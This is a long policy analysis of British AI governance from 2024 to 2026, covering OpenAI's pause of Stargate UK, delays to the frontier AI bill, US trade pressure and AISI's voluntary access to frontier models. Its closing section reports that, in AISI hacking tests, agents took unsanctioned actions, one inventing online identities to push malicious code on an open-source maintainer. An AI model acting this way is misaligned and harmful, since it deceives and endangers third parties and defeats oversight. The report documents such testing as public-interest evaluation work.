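The pause can be seen as pressure on the government because OpenAI publicly made its return conditional on regulation while ministers were still deciding on copyright and an AI law. OpenAI also paused the project rather than cancelling it, so the government could still win it back. Campaigners such as Richards then used the decision to demand action from ministers.

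But a company applying pressure normally makes clear what it wants, and OpenAI did not do so publicly. It was also expanding in London, which undercut any attempt to show ministers that their rules were driving investment away. Lloyd told the House of Lords in April that OpenAI had recently announced a large permanent office in London and would double its staff there.

The record fits a commercial retreat better. OpenAI had promised only to explore renting the chips, and the first phase was already late when OpenAI announced the pause. The company had apparently done little work locally, and it was cutting spending before a share sale. The government gave much the same explanation. In Parallel Parliament's *Capital Investment* (2026), Lloyd attributes the pause to a "wider recalibration" of Stargate around the world, not to conditions in the UK. Ministers had an interest in saying so, since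 it cleared their policies of blame. One commentator quoted by National Technology News doubted that there had ever been clear demand for the project.

QTS's decision to continue nearby also suggests that British conditions did not make such projects impossible, since QTS faces the same planning system and much the same electricity market. The decision is less useful for judging complaints about AI or copyright rules, which hardly affect QTS because it builds data centres for other companies and does not train models.

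The two explanations can both be partly true. OpenAI may have backed out to save money and mentioned regulation because doing so cost it nothing and might bring a concession. Several kinds of evidence would help to separate them:

- **Correspondence between OpenAI and DSIT from early 2026.** A request to change a particular rule, with the project as the reward, would be strong evidence of pressure. A notice that the company was reviewing its budget would point to a retreat.
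- **Draft contracts with Nscale.** If the two companies had agreed a price and a delivery date, OpenAI gave up something real, and the pause needs more explanation than a change of mind about an early idea.
- **OpenAI's decisions in other countries.** If it cut similar projects at the same time where it had no complaint about the rules, British regulation was probably not the cause.
- **The conditions for a restart.** A return soon after a concession on copyright or AI law would support the pressure account, while a return after cheaper electricity or a successful share sale would not.

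The public evidence suggests that OpenAI is considerably more likely to have paused the project for commercial reasons than to put pressure on the government. OpenAI gave up very little by pausing, so the project gave it little leverage unless ministers thought the plans were firmer than they were.

### How ministers responded

Ministers do not appear to have changed any policy because of the pause. They had announced their main help for data centres five months earlier, in November 2025. A ministerial statement recorded by UK Parliament promised growth zones faster grid connections, targeted support with electricity prices, simpler planning and a dedicated unit to deal with investors. The UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* estimates that a 500-megawatt data centre would save up to £80 million a year on electricity. At the same rate, Stargate UK at full size would have saved up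 to about £11 million a year, less than a fifth of the extra cost in the example above.

After the pause, ministers mostly repeated these promises. In April, Narayan was still telling MPs that DSIT "will set up" the delivery unit. An MP asked how the department would prevent more withdrawals. In his reply, also titled *AI Growth Zones* (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Narayan called investment decisions "a matter for private companies" and announced nothing new. Neither he nor Lloyd offered OpenAI a concession on copyright or AI law in these answers, though ministers could have discussed one in private.

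Ministers also did not introduce the frontier AI bill in the eight months after the pause, as they might have done if Stargate UK had been the main obstacle. They may have hoped to revive the project, since Narayan said the government was still working with OpenAI to expand British computing capacity. But the hope of recovering a few thousand GPUs is a weak explanation for such a long delay, particularly since ministers were already postponing the bill before OpenAI announced the project.

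## The timing of the AI bill compared with the timing of the deals

Ministers had already put off the frontier AI bill more than once when OpenAI announced Stargate UK. The announcement therefore cannot explain those earlier delays, though it could help explain why there is still no law.

| Date | The bill | The deals |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | King's Speech promises to "seek to establish" a law | – |
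| October–November 2024 | Ministers promise a consultation "shortly" and a law in the next year | – |
| January 2025 | DSIT promises a consultation by spring | Action Plan recommends partnering with frontier developers |
| 13 February 2025 | AISI gets its new name | Anthropic memorandum |
| Later in February 2025 | Press reports a delay until summer at the earliest | – |
| June 2025 | Press reports a further delay of at least a year | Nvidia and Cohere memoranda |
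| July 2025 | – | Google Cloud arrangement; OpenAI memorandum |
| September 2025 | Kendall replaces Kyle | £31 billion of pledges; Tech Prosperity Deal |
| November 2025 | Minister declines to confirm any timing | – |
| December 2025 | Kendall reports to Parliament on copyright and AI | Google DeepMind memorandum |
| April 2026 | – | OpenAI pauses Stargate UK |
| 13 May 2026 | King's Speech contains no AI bill | – |
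| Summer 2026 | Burnham replaces Starmer; DSIT's work moves to a new department | Cisco memorandum; AI Pathfinder's court case ends |
| September–October 2026 | Burnham proposes a global agreement; Narayan sees no need for a bill | Microsoft leaves the Loughton project |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham puts international principles before a British law | – |

The dates can rule out some explanations, because a cause has to come before its effect. They cannot separate causes that operated at the same time, as several usually did in 2025. Ministers can also act on a deal they hope for, months before it is signed, so a deal signed after a decision is not completely ruled out as a cause.

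### A bill expected within months

On 26 July 2024, nine days after the King's Speech, Kyle said that the government remained "committed to bringing forward AI legislation". A year later, PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025) cited this promise in criticising his successor. In October 2024 an MP asked when the government would consult on a bill. The junior minister Feryal Clark replied that it would launch "a full public consultation shortly" and then put its proposals to Parliament. The law would build on the voluntary commitments that companies had made at the international AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

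On 6 November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the legislation would arrive in the next year, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. He thought the voluntary testing agreements were largely "working" and wanted the law to make them binding.

He also wanted the bill to be short. Computing reported that he had promised technology companies it would not become a "Christmas tree bill", meaning one to which MPs and peers add unrelated amendments. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, cited media reports that the bill's only other purpose would be to make AISI a public body at arm's length from ministers.

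Copyright was already an obstacle to the AI bill. At the Labour conference in September 2024, Clark said she was "in the process of bringing forward legislation" to clarify how developers could use copyrighted material. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reported that she later changed this to a series of round tables between AI companies and the creative industries.

No consultation followed that autumn. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2025), wrote in March that people had originally expected the bill itself by the end of 2024. In January 2025 DSIT said it would consult in spring instead. Ministers had therefore missed their own timetable by the time Anthropic signed its agreement, but a month earlier they were still promising in writing to consult on a law.

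### The renaming of AISI and the first reported delay

DSIT announced AISI's new name and the Anthropic memorandum together on 13 February 2025. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that the institute would gain a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office, and that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle called the changes "the logical next step" and said they would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the institute had concentrated on security from the start, although it had previously invited grant applications on AI's effects on society. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the government no longer seemed to see bias and discrimination as a priority.

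Anthropic gained little from the change of name. AISI stopped working on bias but kept testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, the testing that the bill would have made compulsory. Meyer also thought that the institute no longer appeared to be studying how people might lose control of AI. If so, the change did not last, because AISI warned the prime minister about that risk in November 2026. The new name is better evidence of what ministers wanted to emphasise in early 2025 than of any gain for Anthropic. Earlier in the week of the renaming, ministers had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris.

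The first reported delay came within about two weeks of the Anthropic agreement. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* summarised a report in The Guardian that the bill would not appear before the summer, mainly because ministers feared a backlash from the new American administration. One senior Labour source told the newspaper there were still "no hard proposals" for the bill. Another said that a version had been ready before Christmas, but that ministers were reluctant to introduce it in case it made Britain less attractive to AI companies.

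The second source gives the most direct support in the chronology for the idea that companies had leverage, because it describes ministers holding back a law for fear of losing something that companies controlled. However, it is an anonymous, second-hand account, and the first source contradicts part of it. It also does not link this fear to Anthropic or to any agreement. If the bill was ready before Christmas, ministers could have introduced it in January, before there was an agreement to protect.

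The government did not publicly give a reason of this kind. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025) reported that the government said it was still committed to legislation that balanced the benefits and risks of AI, and that it would consult "in due course". Ministers had earlier said they would consult "shortly".

### From a narrow bill to no date at all

In June 2025 the delay grew from months to at least a year. Tech Monitor, which also relied on The Guardian, reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill covering copyright as well as safety, and that it would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which sources expected around May 2026. This bill was closer to the "Christmas tree bill" he had ruled out in 2024.

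This would be an odd result if frontier developers were dictating the policy. A company that wanted weak rules would presumably have preferred the narrow bill, which only wrote its existing promises into law, to a broad one that might also force it to pay for books and music. But a company that wanted no rules for now would have benefited from any delay, and Kyle's broad bill never appeared.

Kendall had taken over from Kyle by 9 September 2025, a week before the investment pledges. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reported that she arrived amid growing criticism of Labour's failure to deliver binding regulation. After the Tech Prosperity Deal, Sarah Cameron of the law firm Pinsent Masons said Britain now had to attract investment while keeping to its chosen way of regulating AI.

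The government's answers became vaguer after that. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records a House of Lords exchange on 17 November in which a minister said she could not "confirm the timing of any such Bill". The peer who chaired the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects payments for writers, asked whether the lack of a bill in 2026 would show the influence of the big technology companies. She answered that it would be "premature to decide the nature or timing of legislation" until talks on copyright had finished. She also said that AI was already regulated in the UK by the bodies responsible for each sector. In a later written answer, the government repeated that it did not speculate about future parliamentary sessions, and said it would "not hesitate to act" if the evidence called for more.

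The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 was the first opportunity to announce an AI bill under Kyle's revised timetable. Ministers, who had previously postponed the bill, left it out of their plans for the session. Lewis Silkin (2026) called AI legislation "conspicuous in its absence". The closest thing to it was the Regulating for Growth Bill, which included powers to set up "sandboxes" where businesses can test new products, including AI, under controlled conditions.

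### Burnham's international plan

Burnham replaced Starmer that summer. DSIT still existed on 8 July, when Kendall answered MPs' questions as its secretary of state, according to the transcript in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Burnham then ended the arrangement in which one department had both signed the memoranda and prepared the bill, though the merged department has an even wider interest in investment. Narayan remained AI minister and joined the Cabinet.

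Burnham soon came under pressure to legislate. In mid-September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to ask him to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government did not think a ban was the right approach. The same month, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI law with duties that matched the risk of each system. A week after the letter became public, Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a global AI agreement, with the UK as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*.

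At the Labour conference, Narayan gave a different reason for not legislating. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law", since a developer can train on material it owns or has licensed. The infrastructure argument was also strange, because the government was trying to fill its growth zones with data centres. Neither argument addressed the risks of models that American companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

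Narayan (2026) was more open to a law in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave at Imperial College London on 12 October. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said that no country could deal with the new challenges alone. He compared the present to the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament's early laws to protect children in the mills achieved little until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833. He concluded that expert institutions matter as much as laws. The comparison also supports the case for a law, because the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, while AISI still examines models only with the companies' permission.

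Burnham set out his own position on 30 November 2026 before the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs who question the prime minister. AISI had written to him the day before. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) provides a transcript in which Burnham quotes AISI's warning that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. AISI called this highly uncertain. Its main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. Burnham also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

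Burnham proposed an agreement called the Manchester Compact, based on four principles. People must be able to control AI systems and step in when they go wrong. Developers must tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. Developers should build AI for good purposes and keep it away from people who would misuse it. AISI would publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and his office published a two-page letter on AI that he had written to the MPs that day.

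The second and third principles resemble the law that Kyle described in 2024, but Burnham was only asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that, when asked about a dedicated AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He hopes that G20 leaders will agree the compact at their summit in November 2027, though he accepted that governments might need to start some safeguards sooner.

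If ministers keep to this order, a dedicated law is unlikely before 2028, more than three years after Labour first promised it. It could take much longer, because any G20 member can delay the compact and the government has set no date for legislating without one. Ministers did not rule out narrower measures in the meantime. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that they had already proposed new powers over AI companies in October, in an amendment to a cyber security bill.

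Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. All three companies had signed memoranda, but he would probably have consulted them anyway because they are the obvious companies to ask about frontier AI. He told MPs that people in the industry wanted governments to intervene and that "even they are becoming worried" about the pace of development. If that is accurate, the companies were not simply asking ministers to leave them alone, at least by late 2026.

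### Which delays came before which deals

The Anthropic agreement came too late to explain why ministers failed to consult in 2024. The OpenAI memorandum, Stargate UK, the £31 billion of pledges and the Google DeepMind memorandum all came after the June 2025 delay. Ministers had been courting AI companies since taking office, so they might have been protecting deals they expected. Stargate UK is unlikely to have been one of these, though, if the Guardian's sources were right that the government approached OpenAI and Nscale only shortly before the state visit in September.

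Only the February delay closely followed an agreement with a frontier developer, coming two weeks after it. Deals were so frequent in 2025 that coincidences were likely, which makes the gap less suspicious. About 132 of the 301 days between the Anthropic and Google DeepMind memoranda fell within 30 days after a memorandum, the Google Cloud arrangement or the September pledges. A delay announced on a random day in that period would therefore have had about a 44% chance of coming that soon after a deal.

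The Anthropic memorandum also contained little for ministers to protect. More plausibly, the agreement and the delay to the bill both came from a decision in early 2025 to put growth first, which Kyle described openly when he announced AISI's new name.

The critics have a stronger case for the eleven months from June 2025 to May 2026. Kyle was still planning a bill for the next session at the start, but ministers had left it out of the King's Speech by the end. The largest deals all came in between, so they could have influenced the decision. But the copyright talks and Kendall's appointment came in the same months, and Starmer's authority was weakening. Jones (2026) wrote in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* that Starmer was facing his "sternest political test yet" by the time of the speech. The dates fit all of these explanations equally well.

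### Whether ministers moved after the projects failed

The delay continued after several of the best-known projects collapsed. OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026, and the King's Speech 34 days later did not include an AI bill. That interval is too short to be a good test of whether the deals caused the delay, because the government usually settles most of its programme well before the speech and had no completed consultation from which to produce a bill in a month.

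The period under Burnham is more informative because he had not announced any of the September 2025 pledges, so their failure would have embarrassed him less than it did Starmer. Microsoft left Loughton in October, and in November Burnham still put international agreement ahead of a British law.

This is evidence against Stargate UK and the Loughton supercomputer as the cause of the delay, but much weaker evidence against investment in general. Microsoft had abandoned only one site in its plan, and Google was still going ahead with its own plan. The government still wanted new projects to replace the ones it had lost. When its tone on AI risk changed in autumn 2026, ministers attributed the change to AISI's warnings and to cyber-attacks. None said that losing a data centre had given them more freedom to act.

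### Other explanations for the delay

Clark's remarks in September 2024 show that copyright had become tied to AI legislation five months before the first agreement. The problem grew in 2025, when peers held up the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a general law on data, over how AI developers use creative work. Ministers promised talks with peers and creators to get the bill through, and Parliament passed it in June, the same month that Kyle's wider AI bill was delayed. In December, Kendall (2025) gave Parliament a progress report that the Act required.

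Ministers had just seen peers turn a data bill into a fight about AI, and they had good reason to expect a similar fight over an AI bill. This is a good explanation for the delay from spring 2025 onwards, and ministers gave it in the Lords that November. It is a weaker explanation for the missing consultation of 2024, and putting AISI on a statutory footing did not require a settlement on copyright.

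**Parliamentary time.** Labour's first programme of bills was long, and a bill that misses one session may have to wait a year or more for the next. This can explain why Kyle's change of plan in June 2025 caused such a long delay. But a consultation needs no time in Parliament, and the government does not appear to have published one on the frontier AI bill in more than two years. The 2026 programme also had room for bills on cyber security, health data, digital identity and facial recognition, according to Jones, so ministers had time for technology laws but chose other ones.

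**Changes of minister.** Kyle was in charge when the consultation failed to appear and during the delays of February and June 2025, so turnover cannot explain any of them. Kendall's arrival may have slowed the bill in autumn 2025, though she had eight months to prepare for the King's Speech. The prime minister changed after that speech, which could account for at most a few months of silence in summer 2026. Narayan was the AI minister under both Kendall and Burnham, which gave the policy some continuity.

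**Uncertainty about what to regulate.** While the bill was still in preparation, the Tony Blair Institute warned that experts disagreed about which risks were most pressing and did not know what future models would be able to do or how best to test them. This may be why the source saw "no hard proposals" in February 2025. Uncertainty was still a problem in November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put defining the harms and acceptable risks first among the ten gaps it identified.

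Uncertainty about what to put in the law is a better explanation for the first year of delay than for the third. A government that is unsure would normally ask people, but this one kept postponing the consultation too. Kyle's original plan also avoided much of the difficulty, because it started from commitments that companies had already accepted. By late 2026 the committee was pointing to specific gaps, such as the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of a power to stop dangerous work.

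Ministers gave a different public reason at almost every stage. They said they needed to consult, then to write a broader bill, then to finish the copyright talks, and by 2026 they said other countries had to agree first. A few days after Burnham's appearance, Jonathan Reynolds added the danger of losing access to American models, as Constantin reported. A critic might see these changing reasons as a search for excuses, but they are also consistent with a government that met real obstacles one after another and never cared enough about the bill to overcome them. Either reading leaves open whether the companies were the reason for the lack of urgency.

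The fear of an American backlash that Computing reported is another possible cause. It dates from early 2025, almost exactly the time of the Anthropic agreement, so more dates will not separate the effects of the two. The most useful evidence would be the bill that one source said was ready before Christmas 2024 and the advice officials gave ministers about it that winter. If that advice named particular companies or investments, the critics would have evidence that companies had leverage before the first memorandum. If it dealt mainly with Washington or with gaps in the draft, the agreements would look much less important.

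## Pressure from the US government

In early 2025, ministers reportedly feared a backlash from the US government, which can put tariffs on British exports and ask American AI developers to withhold their models from foreign officials. It also lobbies for American companies, so a company with no leverage of its own could still get the result it wanted if ministers gave way to US pressure.

### The AI terms of the Tech Prosperity Deal

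On 18 September 2025, the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. In the text published by the White House, they say they intend to work together on "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and on encouraging the use of American and British AI. They also plan to promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are to develop common ways of measuring AI models, study what the most advanced ones can do, and exchange staff.

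Neither government promised to pass, delay or drop an AI law. The term "pro-innovation" is too vague to rule one out, since DSIT had argued in January 2025 that a law would help growth. The nuclear terms are much more specific. The governments set targets of two years for reviewing a reactor design and one year for licensing a site, and they want "harmonized" regulation of fusion. They set no such aims for AI regulation, perhaps because Britain had no AI bill to harmonise.

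The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) went a little further than the memorandum by saying that the deal "refocuses" the partnership between the two institutes, a word the memorandum does not use. Kyle had already shifted AISI's emphasis towards security seven months earlier, so the deal did not cause that change.

Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought the deal could shape British law over the coming years. It would most likely do so through shared measurements, because if the two institutes agree on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, ministers would probably base any later law on those tests.

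The deal is not legally binding, but Section III links it to trade. The memorandum takes effect "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the May 2025 agreement in which the United States agreed in principle to lower some tariffs on British goods. The US government could therefore delay cooperation on AI over a dispute about food without breaking any promise or giving formal notice of withdrawal, which can take 180 days to take effect. The memoranda with AI companies contain no such condition.

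### The suspension and the quarrel over tax

Within three months, the United States used the condition to pause the deal. British officials confirmed the pause on 16 December 2025. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025), The New York Times attributed it to American frustration with Britain's online safety rules, Digital Services Tax and food restrictions. China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) also listed rules on industrial goods and quoted an American statement that cited Section III.

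The Digital Services Tax is a 2% tax on the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from UK users. It applies only to companies with revenues above £500 million worldwide and £25 million from UK users, as Kirkwood explains.

None of the reported complaints was about frontier models, which is some evidence that the US government cared more about other British rules. But ministers had already postponed the AI bill twice by then, so American officials had nothing to object to. The complaints would have been the same if ministers had postponed the bill to avoid a dispute.

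The dispute over the UK's digital services tax is older than any of the AI agreements. According to Chatham House's *Putting the Digital Services Tax on the table in US negotiations* (2025), Parliament passed the tax in 2020 as a stopgap until countries agreed on international tax reform, which never happened. President Trump's first administration threatened tariffs over the tax that same year. In USTR's *Fact Sheet* on the May 2025 trade deal, American negotiators called it "discriminatory" and "unjustified" and wanted Britain to remove it promptly.

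Starmer's government had considered changing Britain's digital tax but decided against it. In June 2025 Canada scrapped its own digital tax to restart trade talks with the United States. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Stands by Digital Tax After Canada Bows to Trump Pressure* (2025) cited an unnamed person who said that Britain planned to keep its tax and that changing it had not been an option for some time. City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move* reported that the chancellor confirmed that position shortly before the December suspension. It also quoted a British official who called the suspension "hardball negotiating" and added, "We'll stand our ground." Ministers insisted publicly that they would not negotiate away the tax or digital regulation.

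Talks on the technology deal restarted in February 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Kirkwood cites, but the two sides remained deadlocked over the tax and online safety. In April, Trump said he would "probably put a big tariff on the UK" if it kept the tax (City AM, *Trump threatens UK tariffs over digital tax row*). The Treasury replied that the tax was fair and proportionate (Bloomberg Tax, *UK Defends Digital Services Tax as Fair Amid Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). By late June, Trump was threatening a 100% tariff on any country with such a tax (Ingham, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*, 2026).

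Burnham's government sounded more flexible. In August, after the Trump administration warned that the tariff threat was "not a bluff", it signalled that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). But Kirkwood cites a Politico report that ministers were thinking of replacing the tax with "a global solution" once one existed. Britain had planned something similar in 2020, so the offer was smaller than it sounded. In late October Kirkwood described the technology deal as only partly revived and its future as uncertain.

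British ministers kept the tax despite heavy American pressure for well over a year, which weakens the argument that they would do whatever the US government asked. But the tax is a poor guide to how they would treat the AI bill. It raises about £800 million a year, and ministers would have to abolish it publicly and find the money elsewhere. Delaying an unpublished bill costs the Treasury nothing and needs no vote, so a government that refused to drop the tax could well still give way on the bill.

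### Signs that ministers adapted AI policy to Washington

Most of the evidence dates from February 2025, the month after Trump returned to office. On 11 February Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which about 60 countries supported, including France, India and China. JD Vance, the American vice-president, had warned in a speech there against excessive regulation. Later that week Kyle renamed AISI. In the same month the White House threatened tariffs against countries whose taxes or regulations it considered discriminatory towards American companies, and The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the AI bill for fear of the new administration.

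The British government said it did not sign the Paris declaration because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. This is believable, because Britain had organised the first AI safety summit around dangerous capabilities, while the Paris text put more weight on inclusion and sustainability. Refusing also had little downside for ministers, since the declaration imposed no duties on companies or governments. The refusal alone does not show whether ministers disliked the text, wanted to please Washington, or both.

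The Guardian's report about the bill is better evidence because its sources gave a motive. DSIT had promised to consult on a law only a week before Trump took office, and in the next six weeks ministers changed their minds, or at least their timetable. The American election result alone cannot explain the change, because ministers had known it since November. The new administration's early conduct is a plausible cause. But one of the sources also spoke of making Britain less attractive to AI companies, and ministers may not have separated that fear from their fear of the US government's reaction, because Britain becomes a worse place for American companies to invest if the president punishes it for regulating them.

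Ministers did not publicly accept this explanation. They said at the time that they were still committed to a law, and later that they needed to finish the copyright talks first. Even so, American displeasure is a better-supported explanation for the February delay than the Anthropic memorandum, which the reported remarks did not mention.

British diplomats have also presented the country's approach to regulation as a selling point. In July 2025 Peter Mandelson, then ambassador in Washington, told American journalists that Britain, unlike the European Union, could regulate technology in a "friendly way" (Bloomberg Government's *UK-US Tech Union Benefits From Brexit, British Ambassador Says* (2025)). Promoting Britain to Americans was part of his job. He also mentioned online harms and the protection of children, so he was not promising an absence of rules.

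Before taking office, Burnham had suggested that he would enforce regulation more strongly and abandon his predecessor's "tech boosterism", according to Kirkwood. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that days before he became prime minister, diplomats worried about Washington's reaction tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies. Diplomats often reassure allies before a change of leader, and the episode does not show that Burnham changed any policy as a result.

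Burnham has been willing to disagree with Trump in public, as he did over global AI standards at the United Nations in September 2026. Koopman (2026) reports in *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal* that he was also preparing to announce a defence AI deal with the United States on the same trip. The disagreement therefore did not stop the two governments from working together.

Burnham's plan to seek a G20 agreement before Britain legislates further nevertheless gives the US government more influence over British law. The United States is a G20 member, so Trump can delay a British law by refusing to agree, unless Burnham decides to go ahead alone. This would be true even if ministers had good reasons for seeking an international agreement first, for example because most frontier developers are American.

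### Where Washington and the companies wanted different things

American officials and companies both opposed the Digital Services Tax. The British research group TaxWatch found that trade associations for the largest American digital companies had backed retaliatory taxes and tariffs against Britain. If ministers had abolished the tax, nobody could have told from the decision alone whether officials or companies had persuaded them. The frontier developers had less at stake, since the tax targets search engines, social media and marketplaces. Of the four companies with 2025 agreements, Google had by far the most obvious reason to want the tax abolished.

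The companies' interests diverged from the US government's when Washington suspended the technology deal. Microsoft and CoreWeave told MPs in February 2026 that they would keep investing anyway. Ministers therefore faced pressure from the US government without these companies withholding investment, and ministers kept the rules that Washington disliked. The suspension would have been a much greater threat if the companies had also stopped building.

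A sharper conflict arose over AISI's access to new models in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share them with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the request. Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, but said it was working with the US government to give more partners, including partners abroad, access "as quickly as possible". Anthropic's memorandum with DSIT gave ministers no way to require it to share the model.

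A senior American official told Politico that the request followed the existing policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies", although it became public in the week that Burnham and Trump disagreed at the United Nations, which might suggest retaliation. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) supports the official's account. It reported that two people had told CNBC in July that the administration was dictating who could use the newest models, though a White House official said it did not approve companies' releases.

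The White House reversed the decision in October after Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied Washington behind the scenes, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Butcher does not mention any British concession in return. For those weeks the American government decided what AISI could test and the companies followed its wishes, so an account of leverage should cover the American government as well as the companies.

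Trump had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements for AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but some of the companies sounded more open to them. Microsoft had drafted its own AI bill, and Burnham told MPs that people in the industry wanted governments to step in. Britain still has no such law, which is closer to Trump's position than to theirs. American pressure could explain this, but so could companies welcoming regulation in public and resisting it in private.

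The UK government went against Trump's position in one respect. Within two weeks of the White House's reversal, ministers had proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would extend to AI developers anywhere in the world. Smith, who opposes the clause, writes that officials could inspect companies, test their systems, order them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. The clause could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on the developer's model.

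Ministers proposed this just after AISI had regained access to American models and soon after the threat of a 100% tariff. If they had been avoiding every AI rule that Washington might dislike, they would have waited. But the American position was softening. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so a British clause on AI and cyber security was probably less provocative than it would have been in early 2025.

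## The risk of losing access to frontier models

The White House's request in September 2026 kept AISI from testing some new American models for a few weeks. On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, gave the fear of a much wider loss of access as a reason not to legislate. He told the BBC that the difficulty with a legal step would be if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result, Constantin reported. This is probably the most direct public description of leverage by a minister so far, and it concerned access to models rather than investment.

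### What ministers and officials fear losing

Reynolds opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, saying it would be counter-productive. He argued that competition between the United States and China drives much of the race to build frontier AI, and that having no one to regulate is as bad as having no rules. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) also reports a security argument from Reynolds, who accepted that more capable models bring dangers but thought that a law to slow them down could leave Britain without the technology it needs to deal with those dangers.

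He is right that Parliament cannot slow down laboratories in California or China, but that is a weak objection to compulsory testing. A country can require tests for a product sold to its own citizens without changing how fast foreign companies develop it. His point about access does apply to testing, because a developer that has to wait for British tests may sell its model elsewhere first, or decide that the UK is not worth the trouble.

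According to a Guardian report that Constantin cites, officials feared that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator. Britain could still buy the models without that early access. Officials have more reason to fear this than a full withdrawal from the market, because a developer can stop helping AISI without giving up any British customers.

### How AISI gets models before release

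AISI can access new models before release only with the developer's permission. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in evidence to Parliament on 8 July 2026 that AISI had received this access to recent "core" frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). AISI may not have had access to models outside that core group.

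The testers need more access than an ordinary customer has. Developers protect their models with classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. Testing the protected version shows how good the classifiers are, but much less about what the model could do if an attacker got past them. When AISI tested AI agents' hacking ability from 25 to 28 July 2026, it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and let the agents use the internet to measure their maximum capabilities. It could hardly have done this without the developers' cooperation.

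This kind of cooperation has grown through separate voluntary projects. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes an AISI update from September 2025 on the "deep system access" that developers provide. The following month Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they were working with AISI and its American counterpart to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards. The security clauses of the 2025 memoranda add little to these arrangements, apart from Google DeepMind's promise of priority access.

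AISI cannot make a developer fix a problem or postpone a launch. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

In return, developers get their models tested at public expense. AISI's annual funding is £80 million, according to Business Quarter. Narayan told Computer Weekly that the government works with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". A company that fixes a flaw before launch avoids a more expensive and embarrassing repair later. It can also tell cautious customers, including other governments, that a state body has examined its model.

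Cooperating with AISI can also embarrass a company. eWeek reported that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs in its July tests. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One Mythos agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm, but most companies would want to avoid such publicity. A developer may reasonably value these tests and still want to be free to refuse them.

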